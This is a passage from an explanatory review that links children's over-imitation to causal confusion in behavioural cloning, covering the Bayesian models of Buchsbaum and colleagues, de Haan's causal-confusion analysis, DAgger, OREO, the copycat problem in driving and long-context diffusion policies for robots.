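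The refining is less reliable. In another experiment in the review, five-year-olds learned the long method from one adult and then watched a second adult succeed with the short one. They switched to the short method if the second adult was communicative, but kept the useless steps if not, even though the short method had opened the container just as well. A child who never skips a step also can't learn from their own attempts that it is unnecessary, much like the pigeon that hardly stops hopping.

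Copying whatever is available and choosing between methods may be separate processes. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that children copied kind and unkind demonstrators equally at first, and preferred the kind ones only once they knew more than one way to do the task. A child who knows only one method has to use it, whoever demonstrated it.

Marin, Richert and Fong (2026) point out in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation* that these explanations are hard to compare across experiments. Many studies give the same score to a child who taps once and a child who taps five times. Studies also differ in the reward they offer and in what the experimenter says when a child asks a question. A child who wants the reward may then get the same score as one who wants to please the experimenter.

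### Working out which steps matter

Most of these experiments repeat one routine, so the useful and useless steps always occur together. In *Children’s Imitation of Causal Action Sequences*, Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues built a Bayesian model of what a learner should conclude when the routine varies. Such a model starts with a probability for each hypothesis, the *prior*, and updates it with evidence to get the *posterior*.

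Suppose somebody knocks on a toy (A), rolls it (B) and squashes it (C), and the toy plays music. The model treats the whole sequence and each of its endings as candidate causes, so ABC gives the candidates ABC, BC and C. If the sequence DBC also produces music, DBC becomes a candidate too. A hypothesis is a set of candidates, any one of which would start the music. The likelihood of the evidence is 1 if the hypothesis predicts every outcome correctly, and 0 otherwise.

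The prior combines two assumptions: that few different sequences work, and that adults seldom add pointless steps. The chance that a hypothesis includes a candidate a with |a| actions is

$$p_a = \frac{1}{1+\frac{1-p}{p}\,e^{-\beta(|a|-2)}}$$

A small p favours hypotheses with few causes, and a positive β favours longer sequences. The prior for a whole hypothesis is the product of p_a for every candidate it includes and 1 − p_a for every candidate it leaves out.

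Four candidates can form 16 sets. If ABC and DBC both produce music, 13 of these survive. The three that fail are the empty set, ABC alone and DBC alone, since none of them explains both successes. The model then predicts what a learner will do by weighting each surviving set by its posterior and choosing at random among the causes in it:

$$p(a \mid d) = \sum_{h} p(a \mid h)\,p(h \mid d)$$

With p = 0.5 and β = 0, every set starts out equally likely, so each survivor has a posterior of 1/13. BC appears in one survivor by itself, in three pairs, in three sets of three and in the set of all four. Its probability is therefore (1 + 3/2 + 3/3 + 1/4)/13, or about 0.29, and C has the same probability. ABC and DBC have about 0.21 each, because neither can be the only cause. BC is therefore more probable than either full sequence, although the learner has never seen anyone perform it by itself.

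The values that best fitted the children's behaviour were p = 0.1 and β = 1.4. These give a three-step candidate a prior probability of 0.31, a two-step candidate 0.10 and a one-step candidate 0.03. After the same two successes, BC has a probability of 0.34, ABC and DBC have 0.28 each, and C has 0.09. The learner is still more likely to copy a full sequence than a shortened one.

The case for copying everything is even stronger after a single demonstration. For one successful demonstration of ABC, the same formulas give probabilities of 0.74 for the whole sequence, 0.21 for BC and 0.05 for C. If β were zero, all three would be equally likely. So in this model, the preference for copying everything after one demonstration comes entirely from the assumption that adults don't waste steps.

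A failure can be much more informative. If ABC produces music and DBC does not, then BC and C can't be causes, since DBC contains both. That leaves only ABC, with a probability of 1 under either prior. Behavioural cloning ignores outcomes, so a policy cloned from one ABC and one DBC would start with A half the time and D the other half, and would never perform BC by itself.

### The same evidence from a teacher

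Buchsbaum and colleagues tested 81 preschoolers, 27 in each of three groups, with toys that played music. The experimenter said she didn't know how to make the toy go, then tried five three-step sequences, twice each. The toy was actually played by remote control the first time a child performed action C, and only the child's first attempt counted. Another 27 children saw the varied sequences from an experimenter who said the toy was hers and she would show them how it worked.

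| Demonstrations | Sequences that worked | Sequences that failed | Copied three steps | Did only BC | Did only C | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One successful routine | ABC, three times | DEC, EDC | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Varied first step | ABC, DBC, EBC | ADC, AEC | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Every sequence worked | ABC, ADC, DBC, AEC, EBC | none | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Varied first step, from a teacher | ABC, DBC, EBC | ADC, AEC | 14 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

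Seven of the 27 children who saw the varied first step dropped it and performed BC, a sequence nobody had shown them on its own. Only one child did so after seeing the same routine succeed every time. Confusion can't easily explain the difference, because the children in the third group saw the same actions as those in the second, and none of them performed BC. Eight of them performed C alone, which fit the evidence they had seen.

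In the second group, however, it was reasonable to copy three steps. Every successful sequence there had some first step, so the toy might still have needed one, and any might have worked. Under the model, copying three steps and doing only BC were about equally likely.

The model matched the children's responses closely (r = 0.93), but the researchers had chosen p and β to fit these same results. The model also does little to explain the ten children in the second group who did something else, some of whom seemed to be exploring. Because each child gave only one response, the results can't show whether individual children weigh probabilities or different children settle on different answers.

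When the same demonstrations came from the self-described teacher, nobody dropped the first step. To capture this, Buchsbaum and colleagues added a term for how the demonstrator chooses what to show:

$$p(h \mid a,e) \propto p(e \mid h,a)\,p(a \mid h)\,p(h)$$

Here e is the outcome and p(a | h) is the chance that the demonstrator would perform sequence a if hypothesis h were true. Someone who is trying things at random is equally likely to perform a given sequence whichever hypothesis is true, so p(a | h) cancels out. A helpful teacher picks sequences that will lead the learner to the right hypothesis, so if BC were enough, the teacher would probably show BC.

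Suppose a teacher who knows that BC is enough would leave out A three times in four. The teacher is then four times as likely to perform ABC if A is necessary as if it is not. A learner who began undecided between the two should now be 80% sure that A is necessary. This increase comes entirely from what the learner assumes about the teacher, since the toy has done nothing new.

With p and β unchanged, the extended model also predicted this experiment well (r = 0.99), although that correlation was calculated from only a few proportions. The children taught by the teacher were a new group, so the researchers had not randomly assigned children to the two demonstrators. Still, a fall from seven to none is hard to explain by differences between the groups.

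Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues (2025), in *Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information*, showed 39 children aged three to five and 21 capuchin monkeys a sequence of two actions followed by a reward. They varied how plausible it was that the actions caused the reward, and how deliberate the demonstrator seemed. Both factors affected copying in both species, which complicates the usual view that children copy people while other primates look only at the mechanism. The researchers compared both species' choices with Bayesian models and concluded that, of the two, perhaps only children interpret a demonstrator's signals as teaching.

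### When copying everything makes sense

The rival explanations can be put on one scale. Let q be the chance that a step is necessary, L the loss from leaving out a necessary step, c the cost of performing it and s any social benefit from copying. Copying the step is worthwhile when

$$qL + s > c$$

Suppose an extra tap takes two seconds, a failed attempt wastes a minute and nobody is watching. Copying the tap then saves time on average if there is more than a 1 in 30 chance that it matters. A learner who trusts the expert will put that chance higher, since experts have reasons for most of what they do. If the mechanism is hidden, the learner can't see that the tap does nothing, so the estimate stays high. Under both conditions a learner should usually copy every step, and the chimpanzees with the opaque box did much the same.

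In these terms, automatic causal encoding makes q too high, and social motives add s. Copying first and refining later needs only a modest q and a step that takes little time. At the zoo, pulling out a bolt took a visitor a few seconds, so even slight doubt about the box could justify it. The small loss of time can't explain all the copying, though. Adults kept copying when delay could lose them money, and Hoehl and colleagues describe children who repeatedly lost a race against an orangutan puppet because they stuck to the slow method.

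Outside the laboratory, few adults add pointless steps to a task on purpose, so children seldom lose much by trusting them. Hoehl and colleagues therefore regard overimitation as a normally useful habit that experimenters have learned to exploit. Its usefulness depends on the demonstrators. The child who copied the film in 1989 had no way of knowing that the child in it was no better informed about the rewards.

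Seeing other people leave out a useless step can help people avoid copying it. Evans and colleagues (2018) showed four- to six-year-olds several demonstrators and varied how many performed a useless action. When most of the demonstrators performed it, the children did not simply follow the majority.

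## How does a cloned policy come to depend on the wrong cue?

Children sometimes drop a useless step after seeing somebody succeed without it. A policy cloned from one expert's recordings rarely has such an example to learn from, because the expert does much the same thing every time. In their 2019 paper, de Haan and colleagues explained how such a policy comes to depend on the wrong cue, and later work mostly builds on their account or disputes it.

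### Why a past action predicts the next one

They start from a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. At time t the learner observes features X₁ to Xₙ, such as whether a pedestrian is in the road and whether the brake light is on. Some of these cause the expert's action A and the rest do not, but nobody tells the learner which. All of them depend on what happened a moment earlier:

$$Z^t = [X^{t-1}, A^{t-1}]$$

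The confounder Z from the first section is the previous observation together with the previous action. It influences the light directly, and it influences the expert's next action through the pedestrian, who is probably still there. So the light predicts the brake very well, although no arrow runs from the light to the brake.

In the driving log from the first section, the expert brakes in 200 of the 1,000 frames. For each condition, the table shows how often the expert brakes in frames where it holds, and how often the expert would brake if someone created it at random moments, for instance by wiring a switch to the light or pushing a dummy into the road.

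| | In the recordings | If somebody sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the way | 100% | 100% |
| Brake light on | 95% | 20% |
| Brake light off | 1% | 20% |

When the policy drives, it affects the light in roughly the same way as the person with the switch. The light now depends on the policy's last action instead of the expert's, so it no longer indicates whether the expert would brake. A pedestrian still does, because the expert would brake for one no matter who had been driving.

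This is why de Haan and colleagues argue that a policy can only be robust to distribution shift if it gets p(A | do(X)) right, not just p(A | X). They also prove that getting p(A | do(X)) right requires the correct causal graph. Setting every feature by hand cuts all the arrows from Z to the features, so a feature can then be related to the action only if it has an arrow to the action. A learner that predicts the expert correctly under every such setting must therefore have the same arrows as the expert. The proof assumes *faithfulness*, which means that two variables are statistically independent only where the graph implies it.

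Analysing the recordings without intervening may not reveal which features cause the action. The usual method is to check whether a feature still helps to predict the action once Z is known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, a simulated task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They gave the learner the car's position, its speed and the previous action. The previous action shared 0.65 bits of information with the next one, while the two real causes shared 0.38 and 0.71. Once Z was known, all three figures fell below 0.03. The previous action is part of Z, so its remaining 0.027 bits must be estimation error. The real causes had even less left, so the test could not pick them out.

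The test's result would imply that nothing causes the expert's action. The test fails because the car's position and speed follow exactly from where the car was and what it did one step earlier, so they add no information once those earlier values (Z) are known. Much of what a robot or driver sees is predictable in this way, which violates faithfulness, so someone has to intervene to find the causes.

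### More information, worse performance

To demonstrate the problem, de Haan and colleagues trained networks to imitate experts on MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning. In the confounded version of each task, the input included the previous action, either as an extra number or as a digit drawn on the screen. In the original version, random noise replaced the extra number and the screen had no digit. The networks for both versions had the same design and learned from the same demonstrations.

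With more demonstrations, policies trained on the original version approached the expert's reward. Policies trained on the confounded version needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. Yet all of them predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings kept out of training. In Pong, the confounded policy even predicted those recordings better, with a lower validation loss, but earned less reward when it played.

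Pong's scoreboard is a misleading cue that is naturally part of the game. Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) found in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that policies cloned from ordinary Pong screens relied on the scoreboard. These policies played poorly whether or not the score was visible, while policies trained with the score covered played well in both cases.

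It is less certain how much harm the extra input does. Spencer and colleagues, who blame limited data and limited networks, say that cloning gave reasonable results when they repeated such experiments with stronger optimisation and different kinds of network. Their table of scores covers the ordinary benchmarks, where cloning with 25 demonstrations scored −107.8 on MountainCar against the expert's −99.6, and 3,258 on Hopper against 3,554. Cloning also did well on the original versions in the 2019 experiments, so these scores are little evidence of how it performs when the input includes the previous action.

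A larger test supports the 2019 finding. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games, then trained policies to imitate them with and without the previous action shown on the screen. Showing it lowered the average score in every game, from about 1% in Freeway to 64% in DemonAttack, with a median drop of about 27%. The cue therefore harms cloned policies, including those that learn from people, but usually doesn't ruin their play.

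### Searching for the right features

De Haan and colleagues begin their remedy by training one network that can act on any subset of the features. A list G of n ones and zeros marks which features the network may use. For each training example they draw G at random, set the excluded features to zero, and feed the network the result along with G itself:

$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G])$$

Here ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item, and φ stands for the network's parameters. The network needs G because without it, the network could not distinguish a hidden feature from one whose value is zero. After training, the network contains a policy for every subset of features. One policy uses only the pedestrian, another uses only the light, and another uses both.

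Several of these policies may fit the recordings well, so the algorithm tests them on the task. It picks a subset of features, lets the policy for that subset act for one *episode*, a complete run of the task, and records the total reward. Thirty features have over a billion subsets, too many to test, so the algorithm fits a linear model in which each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount of reward. It then repeats the process, favouring subsets predicted to earn high reward.

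Suppose the car scores 10 when its policy uses only the pedestrian, 2 when it uses both the pedestrian and the light, and 0 when it uses only the light or neither. On average, including the pedestrian raises the score by 6 and including the light lowers it by 4. The search therefore keeps the pedestrian and drops the light.

On MountainCar and Hopper, the search identified the true causes and nearly matched the reward of the original version after tens of episodes. GAIL, which trains a policy in the environment until a classifier can't tell its runs from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. But the search isn't pure imitation, because somebody has to score each run to supply the information missing from the recordings.

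If nobody can score the runs, an expert can answer questions instead. The algorithm looks for situations where the policies for different subsets disagree most, such as a pedestrian ahead with the light off, and asks the expert what to do. It then keeps the subset that best matches the answers. This closed part of the gap on MountainCar and Hopper but did not work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think it failed there because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward. In Pong, for example, a player can agree with the expert on nearly every frame and still miss the ball.

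The search also assumes that the features are *disentangled*, meaning that each one describes a single thing. Pixels are not disentangled, because the ones that show a brake light may show something else a second later. For Atari, de Haan and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers (30 for Pong and Enduro, 50 for UpNDown) and rebuilds the image from them. Cloning from these numbers lost some reward even without the digit. With the digit, the search matched that reduced level on Pong and UpNDown and improved on plain cloning in Enduro.

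One test of the need for disentangling scrambled MountainCar's three inputs so that each number mixed all three. With the scrambled inputs, the reward was −145 instead of −137 after 30 episodes of search, and −165 instead of −140 after 20 questions to the expert.

Later results for this remedy are mixed. Park and colleagues ran it on 27 Atari games with the digit on screen, using a scale on which random play scores 0% and a human 100%. Without the trial episodes, it averaged 71.7%, slightly below plain cloning at 73.2%. The trials are the most important part of the method, but adding them back improved the scores only slightly. The autoencoder, which has to separate the digit from everything else on the screen, is probably the weak point.

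*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the subset search to the Action Chunking Transformer, a more recent kind of robot policy that plans a series of movements at once. A simulated robot learned to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other, while six other cubes sat in fixed places. When the experimenters removed the six cubes, success fell from 89% to 23%. With the subset search, success without those cubes was 82%.

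Chen and colleagues also prove that the features need not be disentangled. But their image encoder produces 153,600 features, far too many to search thoroughly, and a random subset alone raised success to 48%. So about two fifths of the improvement came from training with features missing rather than from finding the right ones. The six cubes also probably weren't a spurious cue. A cube that never moves can't correlate with anything the expert does, so the policy may have coped badly with an unfamiliar scene. New demonstrations recorded with one to six extra cubes led to 91% success, which was better than the search.

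### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

An older remedy keeps the same features and adds to the recordings. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, called it DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. DAgger clones a policy, runs it, and collects the expert's judgment of the right action in each situation the policy reached. It then adds those answers to the data, retrains the policy and repeats.

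Suppose the policy that follows the brake light fails to brake for ten pedestrians in a simulator, and each is in its way for five frames. The expert labels all 50 frames "brake", although the light is off. The original log had only ten frames in which the expert braked with the light off, one at the start of each stop. DAgger adds examples in which the wrong cue gives the wrong answer until relying on that cue no longer reduces training error, without identifying what caused the expert's actions.

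DAgger has a better guarantee than cloning's H²ε. Ross and colleagues prove that its worst-case shortfall over H steps grows with about uHε, where ε is the error rate on situations the learner reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the shortfall if the expert takes over afterwards. With an error rate of 2% over 1,000 steps, and an expert who loses at most five points recovering from any single mistake, DAgger's bound is about 100, against 20,000 for cloning. If a single mistake can be fatal, u is large and the advantage disappears.

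Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human expert, on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert, and on handwriting recognition. DAgger remains a standard method, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents it as cloning with an interactive loop added. Its main drawback is the amount of the expert's time it takes. On the confounded tasks, de Haan and colleagues found that it needed hundreds of expert answers for MountainCar and tens of thousands for Hopper. In driving tasks, a human expert also has to judge how to steer out of trouble they would never have got into, without feeling how the car responds.

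Spencer and colleagues propose using a simulator to reduce this work. They run the learner in the simulator to find which situations it tends to reach, then give more weight in training to expert frames from similar situations. In the driving log, the first frames of each stop would count for more. The expert doesn't have to provide new answers, but must have been in such situations at least occasionally. Spencer and colleagues prove guarantees for the method but could not show its benefits on the usual benchmarks, because plain cloning already did so well there.

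### Making the cue unreliable in training

When nobody can let the policy act or question the expert, one can hide parts of the input at random during training, a technique called *dropout*, so that the network can't depend on any one part. De Haan and colleagues tested a version that trains on random subsets of the features and then uses all of them. It helped on MountainCar, Hopper and UpNDown, but less than their search did.

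Ordinary dropout works poorly on pictures because hiding scattered points leaves most of the digit readable. OREO, a method from Park and colleagues, hides whole objects. A network first learns a dictionary of visual patterns from the demonstrations and assigns each image patch to one entry, so patches showing similar things tend to share an entry. During cloning, OREO switches off each entry half the time, along with every patch assigned to it. The digit then disappears from many training examples, and the policy has to use other cues.

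On the 27 Atari games with the digit, OREO averaged 105.6% of human level, compared with 73.2% for plain cloning and 79.0% for ordinary dropout. A few games with very high scores pull these averages up, and the median rose only from 44.1% to 51.2%. In the CARLA driving simulator, with 150 demonstrations, OREO raised the success rate from 43% to 70% on routes with one turn, and from 18% to 30% on longer routes with moving obstacles.

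OREO is less promising for few-shot imitation. With five demonstrations, it did no better than simpler kinds of dropout, which Park and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning the dictionary from so few images. It also works only on images and doesn't identify the cause, so if the cause is a single object, OREO hides that half the time too.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they tested OREO on their own recordings. It improved on plain cloning by an average of 11% in the 15 games with the digit, but scored lower than plain cloning in four of them. Their own method records where the player looks with an eye tracker, and trains the network to be most active in those parts of the picture. This gave an average improvement of 27%, or 29% when combined with OREO. The method assumes that experts look at what matters, though they acknowledge that even experts get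 distracted.

None of these methods fully repairs the damage. In 11 of the 15 games, the policy trained with eye tracking and the digit still scored below plain cloning without the digit. It is better to cover up the misleading cue when it is known, so these methods are for cases where it isn't. Gaze also can't help when the cue is the policy's own recent behaviour, because no single part of the picture shows it.

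### Choosing how each demonstration starts

Pfrommer and colleagues look for the cue to cover without running trial episodes, using rewards or asking the expert more questions. They only need to control how each demonstration begins. In the middle of a run, almost everything is correlated through a shared history. The first step has no history, and if the experimenter also chooses the starting state at random, no hidden feature of the set-up can link that state to the cues on the screen.

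In one cart-pole task, a cart has to move to keep a pole upright, and a coloured square in the corner of the picture shows the last action. The experimenter starts the cart and pole in random positions, and the expert takes over. An autoencoder reduces each picture to a few features. An algorithm then keeps a feature only if some part of the starting state, such as the pole's angle, is statistically related both to that feature and to one of the expert's next few actions. It keeps the pole's appearance because the angle affects both how the pole looks and how the expert responds. It masks the square because, at the first step, the square is unrelated to the angle. Ordinary cloning then trains the policy on the remaining features.

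They prove that, with unlimited demonstrations and under certain assumptions, this procedure never masks a feature that the expert uses. It can still leave a spurious cue in place, because a feature may pass both tests without causing anything. One assumption is that the expert responds only to features that reflect the true state of the system, so the proof would not apply to an expert who is superstitious about something on the screen.

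On the cart-pole task, the masked policy performed almost as well as one trained with the square covered by hand. On a second task, in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, it clearly beat plain cloning but still fell short of a policy trained with the cue covered, probably because the autoencoder did not separate the features cleanly. Both tasks are small simulations. The method also requires numerical values for the true starting state, and each demonstration supplies only one data point for each statistical test, so a handful of demonstrations would not be enough.

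### When the imitator can't see the cause

All of these methods assume that the real cause is in the learner's input. If the expert could see something that the learner can't, more demonstrations may not help. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* notes that other researchers call this version of the problem *causal delusion* and represent the hidden cause explicitly.

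*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of a four-legged "ant" robot in a maze. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only a compass, which a hidden wind disturbs. The wind also pushes the robot around, so the compass reading correlates with the expert's turns in the demonstrations. When the wind changes, a policy that relies on the compass steers the robot into walls. Imitation methods that ignored causes succeeded almost 0% of the time in these mazes. Tagor and colleagues agree with Spencer and colleagues that ordinary imitation works with enough demonstrations when the learner sees everything the expert sees.

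The solution requires someone to supply the causal graph. A mathematical test on the graph then identifies the observations that are safe to use, which here exclude the compass. Cloning from the remaining observations reached 88.9% of the expert's success in a medium-sized maze, 71.2% in a larger maze, and only 30.8% with a humanoid robot on runs of more than 1,000 steps.

Those policies did not use the misleading compass but still failed more often on longer tasks, because small errors carried them into places the expert had never been. De Haan and colleagues had suggested that wrong cues often cause the trouble with distribution shift in imitation. Much of this trouble can remain after the wrong cue is gone, as it did in the maze. To reduce it further, Tagor and colleagues let the learner practise in the maze, using training signals that favoured behaviour like the expert's. Combined with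 the safe observations, this practice raised success to about 90% of the expert's on average.

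## Why do imitators that remember the past repeat their last action?

An engineer can cover up a brake light because it sits in one corner of the picture. A policy's own last action is harder to hide, because a policy that sees several frames in a row can infer it from how the view has changed. Removing the earlier frames prevents this, but a single image doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving.

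*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light. Suppose the demonstration lasts 100 steps, and the expert brakes until the light turns green and then holds the throttle. The expert repeats the previous action on 98 of the 99 steps after the first, so a policy that always repeats the previous action matches the expert on about 99% of those steps. On the road, this policy starts with the brake on and keeps braking after the light turns green, so the car never moves.

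Wen and colleagues call this the *copycat problem*, meaning causal confusion in which the spurious cue is the previous action. They expect it when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can recover past actions from the frames it sees. Driving meets both conditions. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 100 hours of simulated driving, the controls hardly changed from one frame to the next in 69% of frames. Two successive images also usually show whether the car moved, which is a good indication of which pedal was down.

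### Cars that stop and stay stopped

Researchers ran into this problem long before it had this name. Going back to a 2005 paper on an off-road robot, they reported that cloned policies sometimes did worse with a history of observations than with only the latest one. The policies that did worse were often better at predicting the expert's actions in unseen recordings, as in de Haan and colleagues' Pong experiment.

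In 2019 Codevilla and colleagues described the *inertia problem* in simulated driving, where a cloned car stops, for example at a traffic light, and then often stays there. To address it, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, count a test drive as an inertia failure if the car is almost stationary for at least 15 seconds before time runs out. They also count collisions, because a policy can avoid inertia by using more throttle and then hit the car in front.

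Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, explain why training favours the copycat. Let ε be the fraction of frames in which the expert's action can't be predicted from earlier actions, and suppose for simplicity that a copycat has an error of 1 on those frames and 0 on the rest. Cloning then prefers the copycat to the policy that would drive best whenever

$$\text{MSE}(\theta^{R*}) > \varepsilon$$

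where the left side is the best driver's mean squared error on the expert's recordings. In the red-light demonstration, ε is about 1%. If the best driver that the network can represent has an error of 2%, because it sometimes misreads a light or reacts a frame late, the copycat wins.

They acknowledge that the argument is incomplete, because another policy might beat both. A policy that repeats its last action except when the light changes would match all 99 steps and also drive off. But it would match only one more step than the pure copycat, so training would favor it only slightly.

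### Measuring the copying

To test for copying, Wen and colleagues used six simulated robots and hid their velocities, so that a policy needed more than one observation to infer how the robot was moving. They trained an imitator to predict an expert's actions from pairs of successive observations, then recorded the actions of both. For each, they trained a small network to predict every action from only the nine before it. If the imitator was copying its past actions, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's.

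The clone had lower prediction error in all six tasks. The table shows four of the tasks, with rewards as a share of the expert's. The last column shows results for a remedy described below.

| Task | Expert's prediction error ÷ clone's | Clone's reward | Reward with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3.3 | 61% | 94% |
| Walker2D | 5.4 | 24% | 53% |
| Hopper | 8.0 | 16% | 61% |
| Humanoid | 38.5 | 11% | 14% |

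The more predictable the clone was compared with the expert, the less reward it earned. But failure can also make a robot predictable. Some HalfCheetah clones never started moving, and a motionless robot is easy to predict whatever caused it to fail. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so results from a handful of them can't show that copying the last action caused the low rewards.

An experiment by Chuang and colleagues is more convincing because it changes the history directly. They took moments from driving recordings when the car was moving and the policy chose to keep going. They replaced all the earlier frames with copies of the current one, so the car seemed to have been standing still. The road ahead was the same and gave no reason to stop, but an ordinary cloned policy switched to stopping in 41% of cases.

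### Making repetition a worse shortcut

The remedy in the table trains a second network, the adversary D, against the policy. The policy has an encoder E, which condenses recent observations into a summary e, and a decoder F, which turns e into an action. D learns to predict the previous action from e, while E learns to produce summaries from which D can't predict it.

If the encoder removed everything about the previous action, it would also remove most of what the decoder needs, since the next action is usually the same. Wen and colleagues therefore tell the adversary the current action as well. Leaving out a further term that limits how much information the summary can carry, the training objective is

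$$\min_{E,F}\max_{D}\; \mathcal{L}\big(F(e_t),a_t\big)-\alpha\,\mathcal{L}\big(D(e_t,a_t),a_{t-1}\big)$$

where 𝓛 is the prediction error and α sets how much the adversary matters. While the car waits at the red light, the adversary can guess from the current braking that the car was braking before, so the encoder gains nothing by hiding it. When the light turns green, the current action is throttle and the previous one was brake. Any trace of the earlier braking in the summary now helps the adversary, so the encoder has a reason to remove it.

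Rewards rose in all six tasks, though in Humanoid they stayed far below the expert's. In Hopper, a version with the adversary but without the information limit had ten times the error of plain cloning on unseen expert recordings, but it scored 683 points, compared with 293 for plain cloning.

When Wen and colleagues tried the method on camera images in 2021, it scored below plain cloning on all three robots they tested. They proposed a simpler method that gives more weight to the frames where the expert's action changes. They first train a small network, the copycat, to predict the expert's actions from past actions alone. When they train the real policy, they give extra weight to the frames where the copycat fails. If the one switch in the red-light demonstration counts as 50 frames, the copycat's weighted error rises from 1% to 34%.

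The test used the busiest routes of a driving benchmark, with and without the car's speed in the input. The figures are the share of test drives completed.

| Policy | Speed given | Speed withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Latest image only | 43% | 9% |
| Recent images | 33% | 26% |
| Recent images, with extra weight on changes | 43% | 37% |

When the policies received the speed as an input, the earlier images added little useful information and did more harm than good. All these policies had trained on Codevilla and colleagues' extra speed task, so that task had not solved the problem. When the speed was withheld, a policy needed the earlier images to estimate it, and they helped despite the copying. The extra weight improved the results in both cases. Too much of it makes the policy neglect ordinary frames, and it may drift out of its lane. The method could also put extra weight on an expert's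 random twitches, since a copycat can't predict those either.

When the speed was withheld, the policy trained with extra weight also had a lower *unweighted* error than the plain policy, even on the training recordings, although the plain policy was trained to minimise exactly that error. Training the plain policy had therefore failed to find the best fit to the data. This supports Spencer and colleagues' point that some apparent causal confusion comes from weak optimisation.

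Chuang and colleagues instead split the network in two. The main part sees only the current image. A memory part sees the recent images and learns to predict the *change* in action, r = a_t − a_{t−1}, and passes its internal features m to the main part. Always predicting "no change" would tell the main part nothing. Their justification is the inequality

$$I(m_t;a_t\mid a_{t-1}) \;\ge\; H(r_t\mid a_{t-1}) - H(r_t\mid m_t)$$

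The left side measures how much the memory adds to what the previous action reveals about the current one. H on the right is uncertainty. The data fix the first term, so the better the memory predicts the change, the higher the left side's guaranteed minimum. Training the main part also can't alter the memory part, which could otherwise go back to storing the last action.

In dense traffic on familiar roads, with the speed withheld, this policy completed an average of 52 test drives, compared with 34 for plain cloning from recent images and 42 for cloning with extra weight on changes. In the frozen-history experiment, it wrongly switched to stopping in 16% of cases instead of 41%.

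The improvement is better supported than the explanation for it. When Chuang and colleagues trained the memory part to predict the *previous* action, which is what they wanted to get rid of, the policy still completed 47 drives. So most of the gain may come from splitting the network rather than from predicting changes.

### Do newer policies copy too much or too little?

Most of the policies above use regression, which outputs a single best guess for each action. Many current robot policies instead use *diffusion*, which starts from random numbers and refines them in steps into actions that suit the observations. These policies usually predict a *chunk* of several consecutive actions at once.

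Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated the predictability test on regression and diffusion policies in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*. As in the older experiments, the regression policies' actions were more predictable from earlier actions than the expert's were. The diffusion policies' actions were roughly 10 to 100 times less predictable than the expert's. By this measure, regression policies still depend too much on past actions, and diffusion policies depend on them too little.

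Their remedy, *past-token prediction*, does the opposite of the adversary. It makes the policy output the actions it has already taken along with the future ones, so it can't discard the past ones. On a simulated task of fitting a square nut onto a peg, diffusion policies succeeded 79% of the time without history, 17% with history, and 89% with history and past-token prediction. On another task, where a robot had to move a block to the middle of the table and return it to where it started, the corresponding rates were 28%, 20% and 98%.

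Regression policies with the same history returned the block every time without special treatment. On the nut task, history raised their success rate from 19% to 78%. A policy can therefore score as a copycat on the predictability test and still use its history well.

The low predictability of diffusion policies' actions is also hard to interpret. When given history without a remedy, these policies never succeeded at two of the six simulated tasks. A policy that fails this badly may move erratically, which would make its actions hard to predict even if it relied on the past.

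In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the failure to the network design. They trained close to 200 policies and found that the design used in the 2025 experiments did badly with long histories even after they tried to improve it. With another design and the usual amount of data, long histories worked well on many tasks. They found no clear benefit from past-token prediction by itself. Some of the improvement seemed to come from another part of the 2025 recipe, which trains the image-processing layers on short histories and then keeps them fixed.

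In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that fixing those layers made policies with long histories substantially worse. The two groups used different tasks and networks, so their results may both be right, but nobody can yet say in general which part of the recipe helps. Agarwal and colleagues note that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion explains the failures of diffusion policies.

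### What chunks change

Predicting actions in chunks seems to be one reason newer policies handle history better. A policy that predicts only the next action can do well by continuing the last one, but predicting the next 50 requires identifying what stage the task has reached.

Mark and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to type a seven-digit password on buttons whose positions changed every time. The robot had to remember how many buttons it had pressed. They trained a classifier to read that number from the policy's internal features, first on expert runs and then on the policy's own. The classifier's error was 7.2 times as high on the policy's own runs as on expert runs when the policy had learned to predict 10 actions at a time, and 2.9 times as high when it had learned to predict 50.

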